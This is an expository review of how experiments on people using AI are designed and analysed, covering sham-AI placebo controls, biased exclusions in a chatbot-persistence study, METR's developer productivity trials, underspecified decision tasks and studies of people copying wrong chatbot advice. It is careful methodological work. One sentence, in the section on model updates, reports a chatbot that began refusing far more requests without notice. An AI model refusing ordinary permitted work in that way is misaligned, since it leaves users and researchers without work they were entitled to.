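People who believe that an AI is helping them may try harder or judge the result more kindly. Medical researchers control for this kind of effect by giving the control group a placebo, such as a pill with no active ingredient. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, distinguish a placebo study, which compares a sham system with no system to measure the effect of belief, from a placebo-controlled study, which compares a real system with a sham to measure what the real one adds. Their search of a large library of computing research found only four placebo-controlled studies outside medicine.

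They also ran two placebo studies. In one, participants solved word puzzles with and without an AI that supposedly read their stress through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty, but no AI was actually used. The 75 people analyzed (of 100 recruited) expected to solve about 24 of 40 puzzles with it and 21 without it, but they solved 61% either way. The other study, with 255 people analyzed (of 369 recruited), compared two sham systems with no system. Expectations rose significantly for only one of the shams, and neither improved performance.

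The pattern was similar in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), in which 28 students did a pointing task three times with the same ordinary mouse. In two of the rounds, they believed AI was assisting the mouse. Their expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Their speed, error rate, and ratings of workload and usability didn't change significantly, although in interviews many described the sham AI as smoother or faster. The sample was large enough to detect a medium effect but could easily have missed a small one.

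*AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence that believing an AI is helping improves performance. Its 64 participants identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, with and without a sham AI. With it, they answered in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and were right 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4%. The headline of Aalto University's press release, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, is much bolder than those numbers justify. Participants got 23 milliseconds faster from practice alone between the first and second halves of the session.

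Even the seven-millisecond difference may be due to chance. The analysis used more than 20,000 individual answers from 58 people. It allowed for some people being faster than others, but not for the sham affecting some people more than others. The paper reports an effect on speed of 0.12 standard deviations, measured on the difference between each person's two averages. With one difference per person, the result is only about 0.9 standard errors from zero.

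Kloft and colleagues also told half their participants that the AI would make them worse, and those people still expected to do better with it. The online replication, with 90 people in the analysis, tested only this optimism and did not measure performance, so it gives no support to the claim in the headline. Participants again expected to do better overall and to be faster, but those who had to show they understood the description no longer expected more correct answers.

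Belief can affect behaviour in ways that an accuracy score doesn't measure. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) told 30 people that inaudible sounds were improving their thinking during a card game, though no sounds were played. Participants still believed afterwards that the sounds had helped, and those with higher expectations took more risks.

These experiments show that people expect AI to help them, but the evidence that this expectation improves their performance is weak. A sham control is therefore more important in a study that asks users whether an AI helped them than in one that scores their answers.

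None of these shams gave advice, so they can't show whether people follow a suggestion because it comes from an AI. To test that, researchers have to present the same suggestion under different labels. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling a statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they took its advice.

In medical trials, giving the control group a sham system can be worth the effort. In one trial of software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. The review *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* notes that psychological bias could not be excluded. For example, doctors who know they are testing new software may look harder. Wang, Liu and colleagues addressed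 this with a double-blind, sham-controlled trial, reported in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (2020).

A sham control can also mislead by making the real system look better than it is. If doctors relax because they think a computer is also checking, the sham group will miss more than doctors do in ordinary practice. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software therefore needs a comparison with ordinary practice, while an engineer testing whether the alerts are useful needs the sham control.

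### Why studies leave comparisons out

Adding comparison groups leaves fewer participants in each. With 160 participants, a study with two groups has 80% power to detect an effect of d = 0.44. With four groups, the smallest effect it can detect between any two of them at the same power rises to 0.63, and with five groups to 0.70. Researchers can avoid some of this loss of power by crossing two features. Suppose half the participants get an explanation and half don't, and within each half, 40 people see the advice labelled as AI and 40 see it labelled as human. All 160 participants then count towards both comparisons, so the study measures each average effect about as precisely as it would with two groups of 80.

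The AI-alone comparison needs no extra participants, since researchers only have to score the AI's output on cases they have already chosen. Some studies may omit it out of habit, because researchers interested in human behaviour tend to treat the AI as a fixed part of the task. A company selling a decision aid also has little incentive to show that the aid does better without its users, as does a team presenting an explanation meant to help people supervise the AI. Collins calls better performance without users a common theme in research on statistical prediction, and a meta-analysis found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

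A control group without AI can be hard to arrange because participants may secretly use AI, and withholding a tool that is already part of normal care could harm patients. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using staggered releases, in which people who get a system later for practical reasons can serve as the comparison group until then. Sham AI requires deception, and people who are chatting with an AI will almost certainly notice when it is missing.

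### When a missing comparison does no harm

A study needs only the comparison groups that test its claim. A team testing whether a warning reduces over-reliance can give everyone the same AI and vary only the warning. It needs a group without AI only if it also claims that people with the AI and the warning are better off than people alone.

Paying for a control group is wasteful when its result is obvious in advance. People who read no Japanese, for example, can't translate a Japanese contract unaided. In a sequential design, participants' first answers can stand in for a group working alone, though imperfectly, because people who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first answer.

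Researchers don't need a sham to find out what will happen if an organisation introduces an AI system openly. Staff will know that they are using AI, and any effect of that knowledge is part of the result. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers have to decide whether users' expectations of AI are a nuisance to remove or a feature of realistic use.

The AI-alone figure matters less when a person must make the decision, for instance because the law requires it. If the recruiters could not be replaced by the AI, the choice between the two imperfect AIs would depend on a one-point difference that may be due to chance. The figure would still be worth reporting because it shows that recruiters with the stronger AI could have gained almost 11 points by always following it.

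## How a fair comparison is lost during the study

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. Afterwards, people can drop out, break the rules, swap tips or lose interest, and researchers can discard data. If any of this happens more in one group than the other, the final comparison is no longer fair.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) ran into this problem and then largely fixed it. Its three online experiments, with 1,222 people in the United States, tested whether a few minutes with a chatbot leaves people worse at working alone. One group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar and a control group practised without it. Both groups then had three test problems to solve without AI.

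| Experiment | AI group: assigned → analysed | Control group: assigned → analysed | Test problems solved, AI vs control | Test problems skipped, AI vs control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 191 → 185 | 163 → 120 | 57% vs 74% (d = −0.45) | 20% vs 11% (d = 0.27) |
| 2: fractions | 349 → 308 | 318 → 277 | 71% vs 77% (d = −0.20) | 10% vs 7% (d = 0.10) |
| 3: reading | 104 → 85 | 97 → 83 | 76% vs 89% (d = −0.42) | 8% vs 1% (d = 0.42) |

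### A screen that the AI group could hardly fail

In Experiment 1, participants practised on 12 fraction problems before the test. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on the number solved.

To leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems or failed an attention check. But people in the AI group could use the chatbot on the practice problems, so they could pass without knowing any arithmetic. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and 3% of the AI group. Most of the weak participants in the AI group therefore stayed in the analysis, and they lowered its average once the chatbot was taken away.

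By a rough calculation, if the excluded people in both groups had solved none of the test problems, the averages for everyone assigned would be 54% for the control group and 55% for the AI group, and the 17-point gap would disappear. If they had solved one problem in five, the gap would be about 4 points. Experiment 1 is therefore very weak evidence that using the chatbot did any harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and designed Experiment 2 to remove it.

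### Screening before anyone has the AI

In Experiment 2, everyone attempted three easy fraction problems before learning whether they would get the chatbot. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved none of them or failed the attention check, which removed 41 people from each group. The control group also had a sidebar this time, with worked solutions to the three opening problems. Both the sidebar and the chatbot disappeared before the test, so a sudden change to the screen could no longer explain a difference between the groups.

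The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points, and the effect size (d) shrank from −0.45 to −0.20 (confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03). Fairer exclusions are the obvious explanation, but chance may also have contributed, because the difference of 0.25 between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.14 and isn't statistically significant.

The difference in skipping was no longer significant either (p = 0.24), but the chatbot may still have harmed persistence. With 585 people, the experiment had about two-thirds power to detect an effect of d = 0.2 and less than one-quarter power to detect an effect of d = 0.1. The interval for skipping runs from −0.07 to 0.26, so the result is compatible with no effect and with one nearly as large as in Experiment 1.

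Liu and colleagues also compared only the people who had solved all three opening problems. The control group solved 85% of the test problems and the AI group 78% (p = 0.03). This selection is fair because nobody had used the chatbot when they attempted the opening problems. However, the reported counts are inconsistent. The paper reports 143 people remaining in the AI group and 140 in the control group, but removing 207 of 349 leaves 142, and removing 173 of 318 leaves 145.

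The groups still received different instructions. These encouraged only the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, which might explain some of the gap. The groups also lost different kinds of help when they lost their sidebars, since the control group's contained three solutions they had already seen, while the AI group's would answer any question.

It is also unclear how many people quit partway, because Liu and colleagues report only exclusions. The AI group was larger than the control group in all three experiments, with 644 people in total compared with 578. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If the counts include only people who finished, more control participants may have given up on the unaided fractions and left, which would make those who remained unusually persistent. This is speculation, but a count of people who started and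 quit in each group would show whether it happened.

Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in Experiment 2 how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so randomisation doesn't make these two groups comparable, and Liu and colleagues caution that asking for answers may not have caused the lower score.

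The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the chatbot, and they solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. The chatbot can hardly have made them better at fractions if they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more motivated than average. The groups' scores on the opening problems did not differ significantly, but three easy problems are a crude measure of ability and an even cruder one of motivation.

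Experiment 3 used the same design for reading comprehension, with one opening question, five practice questions and three test questions. The AI group solved fewer test questions (p = 0.007) and skipped more (p = 0.008). This time the exclusions removed slightly more of the AI group (18%) than of the control group (14%). Liu and colleagues also dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group to equalise the numbers, and the AI group still solved significantly fewer questions (78% against 89%).

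Experiment 3 supports the claim that people did worse after losing the chatbot, but the size of the effect is less certain. With 168 people, an estimate had to exceed about 0.3 to be significant, so the reported 0.42 may well be too high. Experiment 2 is probably the better guide to the size.

### Skipping and secret ChatGPT use

Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, an epidemiologist who blogs as Health Nerd, argues in *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?* (2026) that the experiments don't show that AI damages people's abilities. He is right that the exclusions ruined Experiment 1, but he describes the screen as a separate three-question pretest, when it was based on the 12 practice problems.

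He also attributes nearly all of the effect in Experiment 3 to skipping. His figures match the paper's, but they don't support that conclusion. The control group skipped 1% of the test questions and solved 89%, or about 90% of those it attempted. The AI group skipped 8% and solved 76%, or about 83% of those it attempted. If the AI group had skipped only 1% and answered the extra questions as accurately as the control group, it would have solved about 82%. Skipping therefore explains about 6 points of the 13-point gap.

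The other 7 points could be due to chance, because the sample is small. However, comparing only attempted questions probably makes the AI group look better than it was, since people tend to skip questions they would have got wrong. Meyerowitz-Katz makes the same argument about Experiment 2, but it is weaker there because skipping accounts for only about 2.5 of the 6 points.

He also suggests that control participants had ChatGPT open in another window throughout. When the AI group lost its chatbot, he argues, many of its members couldn't be bothered to open another and clicked "skip". Liu and colleagues asked the control group not to use AI, but they kept chat logs only for the AI group's sidebar and couldn't see what else was on anyone's screen, so secret use remains possible.

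If practising with the chatbot had no effect, honest control participants would have scored the same as the AI group. In Experiment 2, control participants would then have had to secretly use ChatGPT on about 21% of the test problems to raise their group's score from 71% to 77%. In Experiment 3, they would have had to use it on about 54%. These estimates assume that ChatGPT gave them the right answer every time and that nobody in the AI group cheated.

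The lower figure is plausible. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that about 30% of crowdworkers used a language model to summarise a text when the instructions didn't mention it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. But the rate in Experiment 2 may have been lower, because fractions are quicker to do by hand than summaries.

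Other evidence suggests that cheating was not widespread. While practising fractions, the AI group solved more problems than the control group, which would be hard to explain if most control participants were also using a chatbot. In Experiment 3, the two groups did about equally well during practice, which could mean either that the questions were easy or that people cheated. Participants also had little reason to cheat, since pay did not depend on correct answers and skipping took even less effort. Secret chatbot use could explain some of the gap in Experiment 2, but it is unlikely to explain all of the gap in Experiment 3.

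Meyerowitz-Katz also suggests that people might try less hard after losing any useful tool, including a calculator. The three experiments can't rule this out, because no control group had an equally useful aid and then lost it.

### When people refuse to work without AI

Control groups become harder to recruit as people come to depend on AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in two experiments with software developers. The experiments measured speed rather than reliance, but the same difficulty applies to any study that asks people to give up a tool they normally use.

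For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed their tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether to allow AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

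Becker and colleagues checked for the problems that Liu and colleagues couldn't rule out. In 54 screen recordings of tasks for which they had forbidden AI, they found developers using it in three, at least once apparently by accident. In the recordings of tasks where they had allowed AI, developers didn't use it 16% of the time. The two conditions therefore differed in AI use by about 78 percentage points rather than 100. If permission to use AI affected speed only through actual use, the overall slowdown of 19% would imply a slowdown of roughly 24% (19% / 0.78) on tasks where permission changed whether developers used AI.

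Developers also failed to complete similar numbers of tasks in each condition, seven without AI and six with it, and those who completed everything still took 21% longer with AI. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because a task proved too hard, and told the researchers that the ban on AI wasn't the reason. These checks make it unlikely that cheating or dropout produced the slowdown. The checks don't cover people who declined to take part, and Becker and colleagues warned that developers who relied heavily on AI might have stayed away.

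METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. It paid $50 an hour, less than in the first experiment. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider the results unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and the lower pay probably contributed. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

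One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would save one hour on eight of them and eight hours on the other two. AI would reduce the total time for all ten tasks by 24%. If the developer doesn't submit the two tasks where AI helps most, the experiment will measure a reduction of only 10%.

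This kind of selection happens before assignment, so the comparison remains fair for the tasks that developers submit, although the result doesn't apply to the rest of their work. Dropout after assignment does more damage because it leaves different kinds of tasks in the two groups. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is.

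METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, given the developers and tasks that were missing. This is likely, but the figures aren't a strict lower bound. Developers running several AI agents at once also struggled to record the time they spent on each task, and some said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions.

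Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but METR notes that it would also lead more developers to refuse to take part and reduce statistical power. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments might persuade more people to accept working without AI.

Another solution is to let everyone use AI but vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody has to give up AI, and participants can't hold back work because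 the task is fixed. But this design measures the advantage of one model over another, not the effect of having AI at all.

### Old problems and new ones

Paskov and colleagues sorted the difficulties that 16 practitioners described in interviews by how specific each one is to language models. The table summarises their judgement, which they present as a rough guide.

| How new the problem is | Problems |
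|---|---|
| Familiar from other trials, but more frequent or severe with language models; the usual remedies mostly work | Choosing realistic tasks and measures; recruiting the right people; documenting confidential studies; applying results to later models |
| Familiar from other trials, but the usual remedies fall short | Choosing a control condition; differences in people's skill with AI; contamination and spillover; expectations |
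| Peculiar to language models | A model that changes during the study |

Contamination is the use of AI by people assigned to work without it. One interviewee contrasted it with a drug trial, in which the control group probably couldn't obtain the drug, whereas anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. Spillover is less direct. For example, a nurse in the AI group might learn a useful check from the system and teach it to a colleague in the control group. If AI raises accuracy by ten points and the control group gets half of that benefit, the study will measure an effect of five points.

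Researchers can limit spillover by assigning whole classes or hospital wards instead of individuals, but this reduces statistical power. Suppose a study assigns ten classes of 20 students, and differences between classes account for a tenth of the variation in scores. By the formula for repeated answers, applied to classes instead of people, the 200 students provide about as much information as 69 independent ones.

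Spillover can also occur within one person. In the METR experiments, each developer worked both with and without AI. Becker and colleagues point out that long use of AI might weaken a developer's unaided skills. AI would then look more helpful simply because the developer had become slower without it.

Expectations can differ between the groups too. Liu and colleagues told participants whether they were in the "self-learning" or "AI-assisted learning" condition, which may have suggested how hard they should work. In METR's first experiment, several developers said being in the study sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive. Researchers can't hide the AI from its users, but they can hide group assignments from the people who mark the work or analyse the data, as Paskov and colleagues note. Hiding assignments matters most for essays and code reviews, where marking requires judgement.

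The most distinctive problem is that a company can update a chatbot during a study without telling anyone. One practitioner noticed that a model had started refusing far more requests, although its name hadn't changed. The researchers could no longer access the earlier version.

When the AI is updated during a study, the harm to the comparison depends on who gets which version. If a study runs both groups at the same time and everyone in the AI group gets the update on the same day, the comparison stays fair but measures the average effect of two systems. If the update reaches only some participants, or researchers test one explanation in March and another in June, the change can look like an effect of the treatment. If the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% between those months, people tested in June will see half as many wrong suggestions, and those may be harder to spot. Their measured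 over-reliance may rise even if people's willingness to follow the AI hasn't changed.

### Keeping the groups comparable

Any screening should come before assignment, or at least before participants know their group, as in Experiment 2. Researchers who need participants with basic arithmetic skills should test those skills then, with enough questions to distinguish weak participants from strong ones. The scores can also serve as a control variable in the analysis. Becker and colleagues used the developers' time estimates this way, which made their measurement more precise without biasing it.

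After random assignment, the main analysis should include everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they followed the instructions. This intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of offering people AI, which is often what an employer or regulator wants to know. If some people leave before the test, researchers can calculate the result under favourable and unfavourable assumptions about the missing scores, as in the rough calculation for Experiment 1. The people excluded from that experiment probably took the test, so Liu and colleagues may be able to use the real scores instead.

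Researchers can see how far the comparison has weakened by logging AI use in both groups. Chatbot logs cover only the group given the chatbot, so the control group needs screen recordings or restricted computers. The interviewees also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed removing the data of participants caught cheating, but that can recreate the flaw in Experiment 1. Suppose 20 of 100 control participants cheat. Unaided, those 20 would solve 50% of the test problems and the other 80 would solve 75%, so the whole group would average 70%. Suppose the AI group has the same mix of people, nobody in it cheats, and the AI has no effect, so it also averages 70%. Removing the cheats leaves the control group with an average of 75%, so the AI appears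 to lower scores by five percentage points.

Keeping control participants who cheat is worse if they cheat on the test itself. By getting every answer right, they raise the control group's average to 80%, and the apparent harm doubles to ten points. No analysis can reliably correct for this, so at least the test should be supervised or taken on a computer that blocks chatbots. If people cheat only during practice, researchers should keep them in the main analysis and report how many cheated. The groups' experiences will then differ less than planned, which usually makes the measured effect too small.

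The simplest way to keep the AI's behaviour constant is to generate its suggestions in advance and show every participant the saved versions. This also lets researchers choose how many suggestions are wrong. It doesn't work for conversations, where each reply depends on what the participant writes. Researchers then need a dated version of the model that the provider agrees to keep available, with the same settings and background instructions throughout. They should also save every reply, and test both groups over the same period so that an unannounced update doesn't mainly affect one group.

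## How tasks, incentives and chosen AI errors shape the result

A study whose groups stay comparable can show that an AI changed what people did. To show that people decided badly, researchers must also establish what a good decision would have been, given what the participants knew. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that most studies skip this step.

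By their standard, researchers can attribute poor decisions to bias only if they gave participants the information a perfectly rational person would need to choose well. A good decision can still turn out badly. Someone who takes an umbrella because there is a 70% chance of rain has decided well even if it stays dry.

### What participants need to know

Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people use an AI's predictions to decide whether to book flights that may be late. The table shows the parts of that decision.

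| Part | Meaning | In the flight experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain state | The unknown fact that matters | Whether the flight will be late |
| Prior | How likely each state is before any information about the case | The share of flights that are late |
| Signal | Information about the case | The route, airline and time, and the AI's prediction |
| Actions | The available choices | Book or don't book |
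| Scoring rule | What each choice earns in each state | Lose $0.50 for booking a late flight or turning down a punctual one |

Participants also need to know how the signal relates to the state, such as how often the AI predicts a delay for a punctual flight. A rational person would combine this with the prior using Bayes' rule and then choose the action with the higher expected score:

P(late | signal) = P(signal | late) × P(late) / P(signal)

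Under the scoring rule in the table, booking is the better choice whenever the chance of a delay is below 50%. Hullman and colleagues also give a rule under which booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is late. Under this rule, booking is better only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. Turning down a flight with a 40% chance of delay is therefore a mistake under the first rule but correct under the second.

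In the imaginary experiment, 500 people each make 20 booking decisions. The researchers tell them the AI is 80% accurate and show them a score described as the AI's confidence in its prediction, but don't say how many flights are late. People who also see an explanation follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations promote over-reliance.

Participants who know only that the AI is 80% accurate can't work out whether to heed its warnings, because that also depends on how often flights are late. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 10 of every 100 flights are late, it will predict a delay for 8 of those and for 18 of the 90 punctual ones. Only 8 of its 26 warnings (31%) will be right, so the best choice is to book despite the warning. If half the flights are late, 40 of its 50 warnings will be right, and the best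 choice is to heed them.

The confidence score could settle the matter if it gave the chance that this particular prediction is right, but Hullman and colleagues point out that its description leaves this unclear. Suppose 100 flights have a score of 75%, and the AI predicts that 80 will be punctual and 20 late. It could be right about 68 of the 80 and 7 of the 20, or 75 in total. Its predictions of delay would then be right only 35% of the time, despite their 75% score.

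The experiment can still show that explanations changed people's behaviour, but not that people used their information badly. Even when participants know enough, following wrong advice needn't be a mistake. If an AI makes 20 predictions, each with an 80% chance of being right, and people have nothing else to go on, their best strategy is to follow all 20. If four turn out to be wrong, the usual measure would record 100% over-reliance, because people followed all four.

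Researchers can fix the experiment by telling participants the chance that each prediction is right, or by giving them the share of late flights and enough past examples to learn from. Hullman and colleagues also recommend scoring participants by the rule that set their pay, and comparing those scores with the best attainable score rather than a perfect one. Researchers can then look at whether participants started from the wrong prior, misread the display, updated their beliefs poorly or chose badly given what they believed.

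### Ten studies out of 39

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, mostly from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, the task had right answers, and all 39 papers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Ten of the 39 gave participants enough information, seven in every condition and three in some conditions. Four didn't report enough detail to tell. Only seven of the 39 consistently used the same scoring rule to pay people and to judge them, and 14 paid a flat amount.

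Two authors divided the papers between them and discussed the difficult cases, so other readers might classify a few differently. But 25 papers clearly failed, too many for a few disagreements to change the overall finding. Some studies that did tell participants the AI's accuracy then used cases on which it performed better or worse. Participants who believed the instructions would have been misled into relying on the AI too much or too little.

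Hullman and colleagues defend experiments that spell everything out, even though these may seem less realistic. Real decisions are ambiguous, and nobody tells a traveller the exact chance of a delay. But real travellers, they argue, have their own goals, such as arriving in time for a wedding, which participants don't bring to an experiment about imaginary flights. If the instructions leave gaps, participants fill them with different guesses, and their scores then depend on how well those guesses match the researchers' assumptions.

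This is convincing for lay people doing unfamiliar tasks, but less so for experts, whose background knowledge is often what researchers want to test. Hullman and colleagues suggest recording the person's own prediction first and treating the decision as a choice between that prediction and the AI's. But experts' knowledge can also mislead them in an artificial task. In the British mammography experiment, two-thirds of the women had cancer. Unless the researchers explained this, readers who relied on their experience of screening, where cancer is rare, would have started with too low a prior.

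Giving participants full information doesn't guarantee a useful experiment. Hullman and colleagues imagine a voting study in which participants earn money if their candidate wins a simulated election that ignores their votes. If voting costs money and participants know their votes have no effect, rational participants will never vote, so the study will measure only how many people misunderstood the setup.

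### When the advice is almost always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always say "I don't know". Some participants, chosen at random, had access to a language model's answers.

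The researchers chose questions likely to make language models invent answers, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. Participants in Experiment 1a could query the model live. The later experiments used saved answers, three for each question. Participants could request these answers in Experiments 1b to 3 and saw them automatically in Experiment 4. In the experiments with payment, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know".

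| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI vs with AI | Correct, without AI vs with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% vs 6% | – |
| 1b | No | 44% vs 3% | – |
| 2 | No | 17% vs 1% | 28% vs 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% vs 2% | 33% vs 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% vs 2% | 28% vs 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% vs 8% | 27% vs 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% vs 1% | 27% vs 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% vs 7% | 27% vs 14% |

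In the unpaid groups of Experiment 2, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. In the paid groups, it was 38 and 74. These differences are too large and consistent to be due to chance. The abstract says that confidence nearly doubled, which is true only of the paid groups.

Unpaid participants gave fewer correct answers with the AI than without it, so some must have given up answers they would have got right. Two of the AI's 18 saved answers, a green turtle and a mostly white football kit, at least roughly match the paper's answer key. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored about 11% at most, and the unpaid participants with AI averaged 9%.

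Payment slightly reduced how often participants requested advice, from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in Experiment 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Experiment 3. It raised accuracy with AI by 5 to 8 percentage points in all three experiments that included payment. It also increased "I don't know" answers with AI by about 6 points in Experiments 3 and 4, but not detectably in Experiment 2. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on these answers, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

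Under the payment rule, it made financial sense to answer only when at least 50% sure. In Experiment 2, the average paid participant would have lost about 7 cents over the six questions without AI and 38 cents with it. The second amount is close to the base payment of £0.30. Without this rule, a wrong guess cost nothing, so participants had no financial reason to say "I don't know".

A small change in the task also seems to have mattered. Only Experiment 2 had participants rate their confidence after each question, and its unpaid participants without AI said "I don't know" half as often as those in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the ratings encouraged guessing. If so, they also reduced the measured effect of AI from 30 or 40 points to 16.

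The design isolates the effect of offering people a plausible wrong answer. If the AI had been right, a rise in correct answers would not have shown whether people had checked the advice or copied it. Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong.

Participants didn't know that the advice was wrong. The researchers gave them no feedback, and people who have used chatbots may reasonably expect them to know a film's details. In the paper's sample answers, the newer GPT-5.5 gets five of the six questions right. People also normally stop saying "I don't know" after looking something up. A comparison group given a film encyclopedia with the same errors would have shown whether any effect was specific to AI.

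The experiments can't estimate the harm in ordinary use, because the effect of copying advice depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people copy the advice on 80% of questions and otherwise do as well as the group without AI, which got 27.5% right. Their score would fall to 5.5% if the AI were always wrong, but rise to 72% if it got five of six questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues say their aim wasn't to estimate how accurate AI assistants are, and acknowledge that they haven't tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually right.

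### When half the advice is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied the AI's accuracy instead of making it nearly always wrong. Their three preregistered experiments used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. The total, including a small online replication, was 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers.

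In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, instructions hidden from participants randomly made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants with access consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

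In Shaw and Nave's study, participants solved 45.8% of the puzzles without AI, 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Shaw and Nave call uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender" and treat the gap of almost 40 points between the two chatbot conditions as its signature.

Because they measured both conditions, their results can show how much the AI's error rate matters. The table assumes that people respond to right and wrong advice the same way at every error rate.

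| AI error rate | Expected accuracy with the chatbot available | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | +25 points |
| 10% | 67% | +21 points |
| 50% | 51% | +5 points |
| 64% | 46% | None |
| 100% | 32% | −14 points |

Even when the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it did slightly better on average than people without it. If people responded to its right and wrong answers the same way at every error rate, access would lower accuracy only when the chatbot was wrong more than about 64% of the time. That is a strong assumption, since people may become less vigilant when errors are rare or more suspicious when they are common. Still, it seems very unlikely that a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten would make people worse at these puzzles.

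The 80% follow rate also overstates how often the chatbot misled people. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people commonly give anyway. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't open it, the 14-point drop in accuracy came entirely from the 53% of puzzles on which they consulted it, which implies a drop of about 27 points on those puzzles. The chatbot therefore changed roughly a quarter of the answers on those puzzles from right to wrong, a serious effect but much smaller than 80%.

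Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it. Some of this rise was justified, because accuracy was also about 5 points higher, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 points to 26.

Study 2, with 485 people, added a 30-second time limit for some of them. The limit lowered accuracy with and without AI, and people who used the chatbot still did much better when it was right than when it was wrong.

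In Study 3, 450 people did the puzzles. Some received $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right answers. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. Both may have made people try harder, since accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot also rose, from 42% to 64%.

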